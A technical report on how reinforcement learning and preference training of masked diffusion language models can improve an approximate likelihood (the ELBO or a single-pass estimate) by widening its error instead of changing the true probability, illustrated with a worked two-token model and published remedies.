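# Exploitation of likelihood surrogates in preference training and reinforcement learning

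## Approximate likelihoods and what it means to exploit one

A likelihood surrogate is a computable quantity that stands in for the exact log-probability of a model's output. Preference training and reinforcement learning, which developers use after a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, both raise or lower the log-probabilities of particular answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Most language models can compute these log-probabilities exactly, but diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right,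 generally cannot, so their developers train on an approximation.

Training on a surrogate for the likelihood can change the surrogate's approximation error as well as the likelihood itself. The surrogate may therefore improve while the probability of the answer barely changes or moves in the wrong direction. In this report, exploitation means that a surrogate objective improves because its error changes, rather than the quantity it approximates. The term does not imply intention, because gradient descent follows any parameter change that lowers the loss, including one that only changes the error.

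### Why a masked diffusion model cannot compute the probability of its own answer

An autoregressive model writes tokens (words or fragments of words) one after another and predicts each from the prompt and the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability turns those predictions into the probability of a whole answer. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$, from a model with parameters $\theta$,

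$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The network produces every term of this sum in a single pass over the finished answer, so the result is exact and cheap.

A masked diffusion language model learns to predict masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides. During training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them. To write an answer, the model starts from a row of masks, predicts every position, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats until no mask is left. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes this scheme as the basis of most open-source diffusion language models.

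The same answer can come about in many ways. A model that writes "she sells shells" may settle the verb first and the pronoun last, or the reverse, and at each step the network sees a different context. Nothing forces its predictions to agree, so one order may give the sentence a higher probability than another. If the model picks the order at random, the probability of the answer is the average over all orders $\sigma$ (leaving the prompt out of the notation from here on):

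$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\sigma}\pi_\theta(y\mid\sigma),\qquad \pi_\theta(y\mid\sigma)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi_\theta(y_{\sigma_t}\mid y_{\sigma_1},\dots,y_{\sigma_{t-1}}).$$

Three tokens can be revealed in six orders, and twenty tokens in about 2.4 quintillion. Reinforcement learning experiments on these models commonly use answers of 256 tokens. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that, for an answer of $L$ tokens, the sum has more than $L!$ terms if a step can reveal several tokens at once.

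The model usually tested is LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It is no longer among the leading models in its field. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled the family up to 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces a stronger successor of the same size as LLaDA-8B and describes the original as an initial large-scale attempt. Google and NVIDIA have also released open-weight diffusion models. Measurements on LLaDA-8B therefore come from an early and fairly small member of the family.

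### The evidence lower bound

The standard way around an intractable sum comes from variational inference. Call the unobserved part of the generation process $z$; here it is the order in which the tokens appeared. Choose any convenient distribution $q(z\mid y)$ over it, and rewrite the log-probability as the logarithm of an average under $q$:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y)=\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y,z)}{q(z\mid y)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y,z)}{q(z\mid y)}\right]=\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y).$$

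The inequality is Jensen's. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), never exceeds the true log-likelihood and is far easier to estimate, because an average of logarithms requires only samples of $z$.

How far below does it lie? Substituting $\pi_\theta(y,z)=\pi_\theta(z\mid y)\,\pi_\theta(y)$ into the bound and subtracting gives

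$$\log \pi_\theta(y)-\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z\mid y)\big)=D_\theta(y)\ge 0.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The difference $D_\theta(y)$ is the variational gap. In a masked diffusion model, $q$ gives every order the same probability, and $\pi_\theta(z\mid y)$ is the distribution over the orders by which the model would have arrived at $y$. The gap therefore measures how unequally the orders contribute to the probability of $y$. Turok and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when every order assigns the answer the same probability.

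For example, suppose a two-token answer has probability 0.5 under one order and 0.1 under the other. The true probability is the average, 0.3, and its natural logarithm is −1.20. The ELBO is the average of the two logarithms, −1.50, so the gap is 0.29.

Nobody has to walk through the orders one by one to estimate the bound. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proves that the training objective of masked diffusion is equivalent to that of a model trained on all orders, which means that the same number can come from random masks:

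$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U[0,1]}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\!\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,y_t^i=\text{mask}}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_t)\right].$$

In practice, one draws a masking rate $t$, hides each token of the answer with probability $t$ to obtain $y_t$, and runs the network once. One then adds up the log-probabilities that the network gives to the true tokens at the hidden positions and divides by $t$, because only about a fraction $t$ of the tokens contributes to the sum. The average over many draws approaches the ELBO. For evaluation, Nie and colleagues prefer a variant that draws the exact number $l$ of hidden tokens uniformly from 1 to $L$ and weights the sum by $L/l$. This variant has the same average and lower variance.

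Pretraining maximizes the ELBO on ordinary text, which makes it a natural surrogate and gives a reason to expect a small gap between it and the true log-likelihood when preference training or reinforcement learning begins. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, go further and treat the bound's bias as negligible in a well-trained model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) likewise states that the ELBO has in practice been a tight and effective surrogate in both evaluation and training. Both judgements rely on how a model behaves after it has been fitted to data, so the gap may not stay small when a different objective changes the parameters.

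### Where the surrogate enters training

Reinforcement learning uses the log-probability most directly in the policy gradient, the estimate of how to change the parameters so that expected reward $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Here $A(y)$ is the advantage, which measures how far the reward of $y$ is above or below the average for the same prompt. The update raises the log-probability of an answer if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. When $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ cannot be computed, neither can its gradient, and the simplest fix is to use $\nabla_\theta\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)$ instead.

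Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, obtains the advantage by sampling a group of $g$ answers to one prompt and comparing their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_g$:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_g)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_g)}.$$

These advantages sum to zero, so unless all the rewards are equal, some answers in every group have a negative advantage, and training has to lower their log-probability. Lowering a lower bound doesn't ensure this, because the likelihood can stay high while the bound falls, although raising the bound far enough does eventually force the likelihood up. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *SPG* that the whole objective, with the ELBO substituted, is a valid lower bound on the true objective only if no answer has a negative weight.

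The second point of entry is a ratio. Generating answers is expensive, so proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO descends, takes several steps on each batch and corrects for the fact that an older version of the model wrote it. The correction is the probability ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, and the objective for each answer is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

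Clipping removes the incentive to push an answer further once its ratio has left a narrow band around 1. In an autoregressive model GRPO applies this token by token. A diffusion model has no left-to-right factors to divide, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models*, list several GRPO variants that developers have built for such models. With ELBOs in place of log-probabilities the ratio becomes

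$$\hat\rho=\exp\big(\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}(y)\big)=\rho\,\exp\big(-[D_\theta(y)-D_{\text{old}}(y)]\big).$$

A constant gap cancels in the ratio, but a growing one multiplies the ratio by a factor below 1, just as a real fall in probability would. Clipping partly limits this. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the incentive to lower a bad answer's ELBO disappears once the ELBO has dropped by about 0.22. However, the next batch uses the new model, with its new gap, as the baseline, so the gap can keep widening from batch to batch.

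Preference training meets the problem in direct preference optimization, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before the training, and $\beta$ a constant. Each term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward for its answer. Zhu and colleagues substitute an ELBO for each of the four log-probabilities. Writing $s$ for the true expression inside the brackets, the substituted one is

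$$\hat s=s-\beta\big[D_\theta(y_w)-D_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big]+\beta\big[D_\theta(y_l)-D_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big].$$

The frozen model's gaps are constants that shift $\hat s$, and with it each pair's weight in the gradient. Training can change the trained model's gaps, and the loss falls if the gap widens on the rejected answer or narrows on the preferred one, even when $s$ does not change.

### Three errors that look alike from outside

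The variational gap is one of three differences between the number a training program computes and the log-probability it should use. The gap depends on the model and the answer, so drawing more samples does not change it, but every parameter update may.

Estimation noise comes from sampling masks. Averaging over all masks is infeasible, so programs draw a few, and two runs on the same answer with the same parameters give different estimates. Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The estimate equals the ELBO on average, but training passes it through curved functions, the logistic in DPO and the exponential in the probability ratio, and the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. Noise can therefore bias a loss even when the ELBO equals the likelihood. Reducing the noise brings the estimate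 closer to the ELBO but doesn't change the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood.

Decoder mismatch arises when the likelihood bound describes a different sampler from the one that generates the text. The ELBO bounds the likelihood of a sampler that reveals tokens in uniformly random order, but LLaDA rarely runs that way. Nie and colleagues note that the choice of which predictions to mask again should in principle be random, but they adopt a rule that keeps the most confident ones, with an option to generate text block by block from left to right. The same network produces a different distribution over answers under a different rule, so a bound could be perfectly tight for the random-order sampler and still misstate the probabilities of the text that users receive.

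For many such rules, the likelihood can be computed exactly. Turok and colleagues observe that a deterministic rule gives probability zero to all orders but one. Replaying the generation with the true tokens revealed in place of sampled ones finds that order, and the log-probabilities along it sum to the exact log-likelihood under that decoder. This requires one pass of the network per generation step. The method fails for decoders that choose positions at random or re-mask tokens they have already revealed.

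For LLaDA-8B with a confidence rule, the exact score lowers perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better) from 15.29 to 14.50 on Wikitext, from 39.04 to 36.00 on Lambada and from 85.17 to 78.91 on AG News. The log-probability difference is 0.05 to 0.08 per token, which would add up to about 14 to 21 over 256 tokens at the same rate. This difference combines the variational gap with decoder mismatch, because the two scores refer to different samplers, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The result casts some doubt on the view that the ELBO is tight, but it is less informative about training, where a constant error would mostly cancel.

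The error varies across answers, though. On six multiple-choice tests, the program picks the highest-scoring option, so an error common to all options would not change its choice. But replacing the ELBO with the exact score under the confidence rule raised LLaDA-8B's average accuracy from 54.3 to 56.8 percent, and its accuracy on reading comprehension questions from the American law school admission test rose from 55.4 to 60.2 percent.

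### Two routes to exploitation

One way to exploit a surrogate is through errors that differ between outputs. Selecting outputs by their surrogate score tends to favor those whose score is too high, and a harder search finds larger errors. This can happen even when the surrogate is fixed, as is well known for policies optimized against a learned simulator or a frozen reward model. Among likelihood surrogates, an example would be picking the answer with the highest ELBO from several candidates. The danger is smaller in ordinary reinforcement learning on a diffusion model, because the reward determines which answers to encourage and the surrogate only affects how the parameters respond.

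The other route changes the scorer. A likelihood surrogate is computed by the very network in training, so its error on a given answer is as trainable as anything else:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla_\theta D_\theta(y).$$

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DiPOD* that when an answer has a negative advantage, the update can lower the ELBO either by lowering the likelihood, as intended, or by widening the gap, which they call "cheating". Their plainer account of the work, *A Variational Lens to RL in Diffusion Models* by Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes widening the gap as a loophole that damages the structure of the diffusion model instead of improving its behavior. In the two-token case above, if the less probable order dropped from 0.1 toward zero, the ELBO would fall without limit, but the true probability would fall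 only from 0.3 toward 0.25.

Positive advantages are safer than negative ones, though not perfectly safe. The ELBO of a good answer can rise because its gap to the log-likelihood shrinks, and if the gap shrinks by more than the ELBO rises, the likelihood falls. This effect is limited because the gap can't shrink below zero, whereas negative advantages can lower the ELBO by widening the gap without limit.

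There is a good argument that none of this matters early in training, but it does not cover later steps. The gap is never negative, so a gap of zero is a minimum. If the gap varies smoothly with the parameters, its gradient there is also zero, and the ELBO's gradient equals the likelihood's. Jiang and colleagues extend this to small gaps by showing that the size of the unwanted gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the gap. A well-pretrained model would therefore begin with nearly correct updates, which fits the observation that ELBO-based methods often raise reward at first. But training on reward moves the parameters away from their pretrained values, and the plain objective has no term that keeps the gap small. Jiang and colleagues use the name "double drift" for the sequence in which the bound separates from the likelihood and the update direction then separates from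 the true policy gradient.

The algebra shows only that the loophole exists. How much of an update exploits the loophole depends on the network, the data and the step size, and has to be measured. Surrogates that take less compute have a related weakness. A single-pass estimate predicts all tokens at once and treats them as independent, so it usually cannot be exact even for a perfectly trained model.

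### What would count as evidence

Demonstrating exploitation requires measuring both the surrogate and the true quantity. During training, the surrogate objective should improve without a matching improvement in the true likelihood of the same answers, or in the true return (the average reward of what the model now writes). The error should also grow in the direction that improves the objective. With an ELBO, the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood should widen on answers with a negative advantage, or on the rejected answer in a preference pair. If the gap widened on good and bad answers alike, that would suggest general damage to the model, because a wider gap on good answers makes the objective worse. Exploitation can also be partial. If an answer's ELBO falls by 5 and its log-likelihood falls by 3, most of the drop is the intended fall in likelihood and the remaining 2 are error.

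Unstable training alone is weak evidence of exploitation. A reward curve that climbs and then collapses could also come from noise in the probability ratios, a mismatched decoder, or steps that are too large. Drawing many more samples for each ELBO should fix a failure due to noise but not one due to exploitation, and scoring the answers under the decoder that produced them exposes a mismatch. The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is harder to measure in a large model, because it is defined for a random-order decoder, while the exact likelihood that Turok and colleagues compute is for a deterministic one. In very small models, both decoders' likelihoods can be calculated directly.

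Experiments on LLaDA-8B mostly report accuracy on four tests instead. Jiang and colleagues collect figures for the instruction-tuned model before any reinforcement learning, with answers of 256 tokens. It scores 77.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and 32.4 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems from math competitions. It scores 16.8 percent on Countdown, where it must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and 6.7 percent on Sudoku, where it must complete a grid without repeating a symbol in any row, column or box.

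A program can check the answer in all four, so a high score reflects correct answers and not a judge's mistakes. For the same reason, exploitation of the likelihood surrogate would appear as reward that stalls or falls while the surrogate objective keeps improving, not as the suspiciously high reward usually seen when a policy exploits a reward model. Accuracy alone cannot reveal that pattern, and a remedy that raises accuracy may have done so by stabilizing training in some way other than preventing exploitation.

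## A two-token model in which the error can be computed

The smallest masked diffusion model with a variational gap generates two tokens, each of them A or B. It starts from two masks and reveals the positions in random order. There are only four possible answers and two orders, so the exact likelihood, ELBO and gap can be computed with a pocket calculator. Wang and colleagues used the model to illustrate how different bounds behave, and Jiang and colleagues later trained it. Any error in this model is the variational gap, because there is no estimation noise (nothing needs sampling) and no decoder mismatch (the decoder actually picks the order at random).

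### Two orders, two distributions

Six probabilities define the model. Two apply when both positions are masked: the chance that the first token is A and the chance that the second token is A. The other four apply when one position is masked and the other shows an A or a B. Revealing the first position first uses three of the six probabilities, and revealing the second position first uses the other three, so each order has its own distribution over the four answers. Similarly, *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) points out that larger masked models' predictions for each token given all the others need not fit any single joint distribution.

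Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the answer AA along the two orders. Then

$$\log\pi(\mathrm{AA})=\ln\frac{p_1+p_2}{2},\qquad \mathrm{ELBO}(\mathrm{AA})=\frac{\ln p_1+\ln p_2}{2}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the logarithm of $(p_1+p_2)/(2\sqrt{p_1p_2})$. That fraction is the average of $\sqrt{p_1/p_2}$ and its inverse, which is a hyperbolic cosine, so

$$\text{gap}=\ln\cosh\frac{\delta}{2},\qquad \delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

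The gap depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. For small disagreements it is about $\delta^2/8$. If one order makes AA 1.5 times as probable as the other does, the gap is only 0.02 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). For large disagreements it grows in proportion to $\delta$ and has no upper limit.

Suppose both orders give AA a probability of 0.25, and an update then moves them to 0.49 and 0.01. The likelihood is still 0.25, but the ELBO falls from −1.386 to −2.659 because the geometric mean of the two probabilities drops from 0.25 to 0.07. If the update was meant to suppress AA, the ELBO would show 1.27 nats of progress, or a probability ratio of 0.28, even though AA is as likely as before.

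The rest of the distribution need not change. The table shows an update that leaves it unchanged, starting from a model that gives every answer a probability of 0.25 along both orders. The rewards are the ones Jiang and colleagues use.

| Answer | Reward | Probability, first token first | Probability, second token first | Likelihood | Change in ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.27 |
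| AB | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| BA | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −1.27 |
| BB | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model writes the same answers with the same frequencies as before, so its average reward stays at 0.875. Only the two answers with below-average reward have lost ELBO. The surrogate objective weights each answer's ELBO by the answer's probability and its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This objective rises by 0.08, and the entire increase is error.

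### Raising a lower bound and lowering it

Good answers do not offer the same loophole, at least at first. Suppose the gap on an answer is zero and an update raises its ELBO. Then

$$\log\pi_{\text{new}}\;\ge\;\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{new}}\;>\;\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}\;=\;\log\pi_{\text{old}}.$$

The likelihood must have risen by at least as much as the ELBO. The argument uses only the definition of a lower bound, so it holds for a model of any size and an answer of any length.

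An update that lowers the ELBO does not guarantee a lower likelihood, and can even raise it. If the probabilities of AA under the two orders change from 0.25 each to 0.60 and 0.01, the overall probability of AA rises from 0.25 to 0.305, while its ELBO falls by 1.17 nats.

The guarantee for good answers also depends on the gap starting at zero. If a model that has already reached 0.49 and 0.01 moves to 0.16 and 0.16, its likelihood falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but the ELBO rises by 0.83 nats, from −2.659 to −1.833. The ELBO rises because the gap shrinks from 1.27 nats to zero, which more than offsets the fall in log-likelihood.

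A high exact ELBO therefore guarantees that an answer is likely. For example, a value of −1.386 means a probability of at least 0.25. A low ELBO shows very little, since a value of −2.659 is consistent with any probability from 0.07 to 0.50, and however far the ELBO falls, the true probability of AA may still be close to one half. A low value is even less informative for longer answers, because they have more orders and one order out of thousands is enough to make the ELBO low. The guarantee holds only for the exact ELBO, since an estimate from a few random masks can exceed the true log-likelihood.

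Wang and colleagues explain the asymmetry through gradients. They consider one token whose probability depends on what the model can see, say 0.7 in one context and 0.1 in the other. The ELBO's gradient with respect to each probability p is 1/(2p), or about 0.71 and 5. An update that lowers the ELBO therefore pushes seven times as hard on the probability that is already low, and has comparatively little effect on the larger one, which matters more for the likelihood. When an update raises the ELBO, the same imbalance helps, because it pushes the lower probability up harder.

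The contrast is milder in practice than these figures suggest, because training adjusts log-odds, not probabilities. The two gradients with respect to log-odds are 0.15 and 0.45. As the smaller prediction's probability approaches zero, its gradient levels off near one half instead of growing without bound. The ELBO can therefore keep falling long after that prediction has stopped contributing to the likelihood.

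### Training the model

The table shows that a harmful update exists, but gradient descent might never find it. Jiang and colleagues tested whether it would by running 1,500 steps with exact gradients, the rewards above and a learning rate of 0.1. All six parameters started at the same value, so the two orders initially agreed on every answer and the gap was zero.

They compared the plain ELBO gradient, which they label FPO after a method for controlling robots, with SPG, which uses an approximate upper bound for answers with a negative advantage. They then added their own remedy, DiPOD, to each, which includes a self-distillation term that raises the ELBO of whatever the model currently writes. The gap grew substantially under the plain ELBO gradient. It grew less under SPG but was still considerable. Adding self-distillation kept it under control in both cases.

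The experiment is good evidence that the loophole does not depend on noisy estimates or an unusual decoder, because it had neither. It is weaker evidence about how much damage the loophole does. The published curves show the gap but not the average reward, and the task is easy, since any policy that always puts B second earns the full reward. The comparison also has no run on the exact policy gradient. Such a run would have produced a gap too, for reasons unrelated to exploitation, so it is unclear how much of the gap's growth the surrogate caused.

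The choice of rewards also matters, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as without loss of generality. If AB and BA earned the same reward, the two positions would be interchangeable, so the gap between the two orders on AA would stay at zero throughout training.

### How the double drift starts and feeds itself

Both steps of the double drift that Jiang and colleagues describe are visible in the algebra of the two-token model.

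Because the gap starts at zero, the first update is identical to the exact policy gradient, but it still makes the two orders disagree about the first token. When the model reveals the second token first and it turns out to be B, the reward is 1 whatever the first token is, so the update doesn't change the prediction for the first token. When the model reveals the first token first, the update favors A, because the second token may still turn out to be A and AA earns more than BA. Training for reward is therefore enough on its own to cause the first drift, that of the ELBO away from the likelihood.

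The second drift, in the direction of the update, follows from how each gradient divides its effort between the orders. Write $p_i(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$ along order $i$, and $\pi(y)$ for the average of the two. The parameters of order $i$ then receive

$$\text{exact: }\;\tfrac12\sum_y p_i(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log p_i(y),\qquad \text{ELBO: }\;\tfrac12\sum_y \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log p_i(y).$$

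The two expressions differ only in their weights. The exact gradient weights each order in proportion to how often that order produces the answer, while the ELBO gradient weights both orders equally. The two orders produce AA with probabilities 0.49 and 0.01, so the exact weights are 0.245 and 0.005, whereas the ELBO gives 0.125 to each. The ELBO weight is about half the exact weight for the order that produces nearly all the bad answers, and 25 times the exact weight for the order that has almost stopped producing them.

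When an answer is bad, the order that gives it less probability gets an excessive push downward, so the gap between the orders keeps widening. The gap closes when an answer is good, because the lagging order gets an excessive push upward. The error therefore concentrates on answers with a negative advantage. This pattern distinguishes exploitation from a general loosening of the bound.

SPG weakens this feedback but doesn't remove it. With the approximate upper bound and settings from the experiment, the update in the table would still improve SPG's objective, by about 0.005 instead of 0.08. This is consistent with the smaller but persistent gap that Jiang and colleagues observed.

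### A limit on the gradient's bias

In full, the square-root limit that Jiang and colleagues prove for the unwanted part of the gradient is

$$\lVert G-\nabla J\rVert\;\le\;A_{\max}\sqrt{2L\,\bar D}.$$

Here $G$ is the average ELBO-based update, $\nabla J$ is the true policy gradient, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. $\bar D$ is the gap averaged over the current model's answers. The smoothness constant $L$ bounds how quickly the gap's gradient can change with the parameters.

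The proof uses the fact that a smooth nonnegative function cannot be steep where it is close to zero. A downhill step of length $\lVert\nabla D\rVert/L$ lowers the gap $D$ by at least $\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2/2L$. The gap cannot become negative, so it must have been at least that large before the step, which gives $\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2\le 2LD$. The unwanted part of the update on each answer is the advantage times $\nabla D$, and averaging over answers gives the result.

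The two-token model illustrates how loose the limit is. As a function of $\delta$, the gap has slope $\tfrac12\tanh(\delta/2)$ and a smoothness constant of one quarter. At 0.49 and 0.01, the slope is 0.48, while the limit is 0.80.

Because the bound depends on the square root of the average gap, cutting the gap by a factor of 100 cuts the permitted bias only by a factor of 10. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so a large gap doesn't prove that an update is wrong. A gap that stays constant as the parameters move has no gradient and doesn't bias the update. Nobody knows $L$ for a network with billions of parameters, so we can't use the formula to work out in advance how much of a gap is safe. The formula also covers only the exact ELBO, so it leaves out sampling error.

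### From six parameters to billions

The least realistic feature of the experiment is that the gap starts at zero. *TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in a pretrained model that writes text from left to right in blocks of four tokens, with a random order inside each block. Four tokens have only 24 possible orders, so the sum over all of them can be computed exactly. The exact perplexity was 18.46, and the ELBO gave 21.36.

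That is a gap of about 0.15 nats per token. In the two-token model, the gap would be this large if one order made the answer about five times as probable as the other order did. At the same rate, a 256-token answer would start with a gap of about 37 nats. A constant gap cancels out of a probability ratio, but if this one grew by only 1 percent, the computed ratio would fall by nearly a third. So a real model may already have some of the second drift when training starts, and the proof that raising the ELBO must raise the likelihood does not strictly apply to it even at the first step.

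The measurement is hard to extend to models such as LLaDA-8B, which can reveal tokens in any order across the whole answer. Ivanov and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the likelihood for cases with too many orders to enumerate, but they expect it to work poorly on answers of hundreds of tokens that are not divided into blocks, because the total probability becomes too small to estimate reliably.

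The small model probably exaggerates the independence of the orders. It has six independent parameters, one for each context, so training can ruin the prediction for one order without changing the prediction for the other. A large network computes all its predictions with the same weights. An update that makes a token improbable in one context will usually make it less probable in similar contexts too, which would lower the likelihood as intended. Sharing weights could also do harm, by spreading a gap from bad answers to good ones that resemble them.

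In another respect the model understates the problem. An answer with a probability above one half leaves little room for exploitation. At 0.9, for example, the gap cannot exceed 0.01 nats, because neither order's probability can go above 1. Two-token answers can easily be that probable, but an answer of several hundred tokens almost never is, and it has vastly more orders whose probabilities can differ.

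The model also simplifies by assuming that the decoder reveals tokens in random order. The update in the table is harmless under that assumption, but not under a deterministic rule. If the decoder always revealed the first token first, the update would raise the probability of writing AA from 25 to 49 percent, even though it lowers the ELBO of AA by 1.27 nats.

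## Single-pass estimates and the decoder actually used

Models with billions of parameters usually have neither the exact ELBO nor the random-order decoder of the two-token model. For these models, the likelihood surrogate that takes the least compute needs one network pass per answer, but it can be too high or too low.

### One pass over a fully masked answer

The single-pass estimate comes from d1, a training method that appeared in April 2025 and whose reinforcement learning stage goes by the name diffu-GRPO. To score an answer that the model has already written, the program replaces all of its tokens with masks. It also masks a small random share of the prompt, drawn afresh for each update, so that repeated updates on the same answer don't all use an identical input. It then runs the network once and looks up, at each position, the probability of the token that the answer has there. With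 $x'$ for the partly masked prompt,

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x',\text{all answer tokens masked}).$$

For GRPO, d1 forms and clips a separate probability ratio for each token. Adding up the tokens' log-probabilities amounts to assuming that the tokens are independent given the prompt, which the literature calls a mean-field approximation.

Suppose a model writes only AA or BB, each half the time, and reveals one token at a time. When both positions are masked, it gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each at either position. Once one token is visible, it fills the other position with the same token. The single-pass estimate is therefore 0.25 for all four possible answers. This is too low for AA, whose true probability is 0.5, and too high for AB, which the model never writes, so the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The ELBO is exact here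 because both orders give AA a probability of 0.5 and AB a probability of zero.

Averaged over the answers the model samples, the single-pass log-probability is never higher than the true one. The single-pass estimates for all possible answers sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. The average shortfall is the KL divergence from the true distribution to this one, which is never negative and is 0.69 nats in the example. A model that never samples an overrated answer like AB never trains on it, which may make such answers seem harmless.

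Suppose instead that the model makes mistakes, as real models do, and copies the visible token correctly only 90 percent of the time. It then writes AB and BA in 5 percent of cases each, and only AB earns a reward. Whenever the model writes AB, the update raises AB's single-pass estimate. That estimate uses only two of the model's six probabilities, those of A in the first position and B in the second when both positions are masked. If the six probabilities are independent parameters, training pushes these two toward 1 and doesn't change how accurately the model copies.

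| Answer | Estimate before | True probability before | Estimate after | True probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

According to the estimate, the model has become certain to write the rewarded answer, AB, but it actually writes AB 10 percent of the time, and the average reward stays at that level however long training continues. Training can therefore favor an answer that the estimate overrates, even when it learns only from samples, as long as that answer is sampled occasionally. In this example, the ELBO starts with a gap of zero, so it could not have risen more than the log-likelihood did.

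The example is a worst case, because the shared weights of a large network would usually make B more probable next to a visible A as well. The result also depends on the decoder. If the decoder revealed both tokens in one step, the single-pass estimate would be exact, and the trained model would generate AB every time.

### How large the error is in practice

Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DiFFPO*, compared the network's prediction at each decoding step with its prediction for the same position from a fully masked answer, using 100 prompts per dataset. The two match at the first step, when the answer is still all masks, and the average KL divergence between them grows with every later step. The single-pass estimate's error is therefore largest for the tokens revealed last, which include the final result when a math solution is written block by block.

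They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and $M$, and the KL divergence from the surrogate distribution to the true one stays below $\varepsilon^2$ for every setting of the parameters, the true average reward is at most $\sqrt2 M\varepsilon$ below the average reward under the surrogate. A small $\varepsilon$ would therefore rule out serious exploitation. However, the bound is useless once the divergence reaches 0.5 nats, because the permitted gap then equals the whole range of the reward. The two-token model that miscopies one time in ten starts at 0.51 nats, and the distributions can diverge far more over a 256-token answer.

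Their remedy adds a second pass. The program picks a random decoding step and scores the tokens revealed up to that step from the fully masked answer, as d1 does. It scores the remaining tokens from the partial answer at that step. Zhao and colleagues prove that this cannot increase the average divergence if a more recent partial answer always predicts the next token at least as well as an older one. They then weight each token by the ratio of its surrogate probability to its true probability under the older model, capped at a constant, to correct for sampling from one distribution while training the other.

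On LLaDA-8B, d1 raised Countdown accuracy from 18.4 to 34.4 percent. The second pass brought it to 44.5 percent and the weighting to 48.8. Sudoku accuracy rose from 24.5 percent with d1 to 29.7 with the second pass and 43.2 with the weighting, while MATH500 accuracy changed little, from 35.6 to 35.8 and 36.4. The closer approximation helped on the puzzles, but the figures are the best of five random seeds for each method. The second pass also shortened the average Countdown answer from 176 tokens to 79, so it changed more than the accuracy of the probabilities. The divergence measurements cover decoding steps rather than training steps, so they don't show whether training with d1 increases the error.

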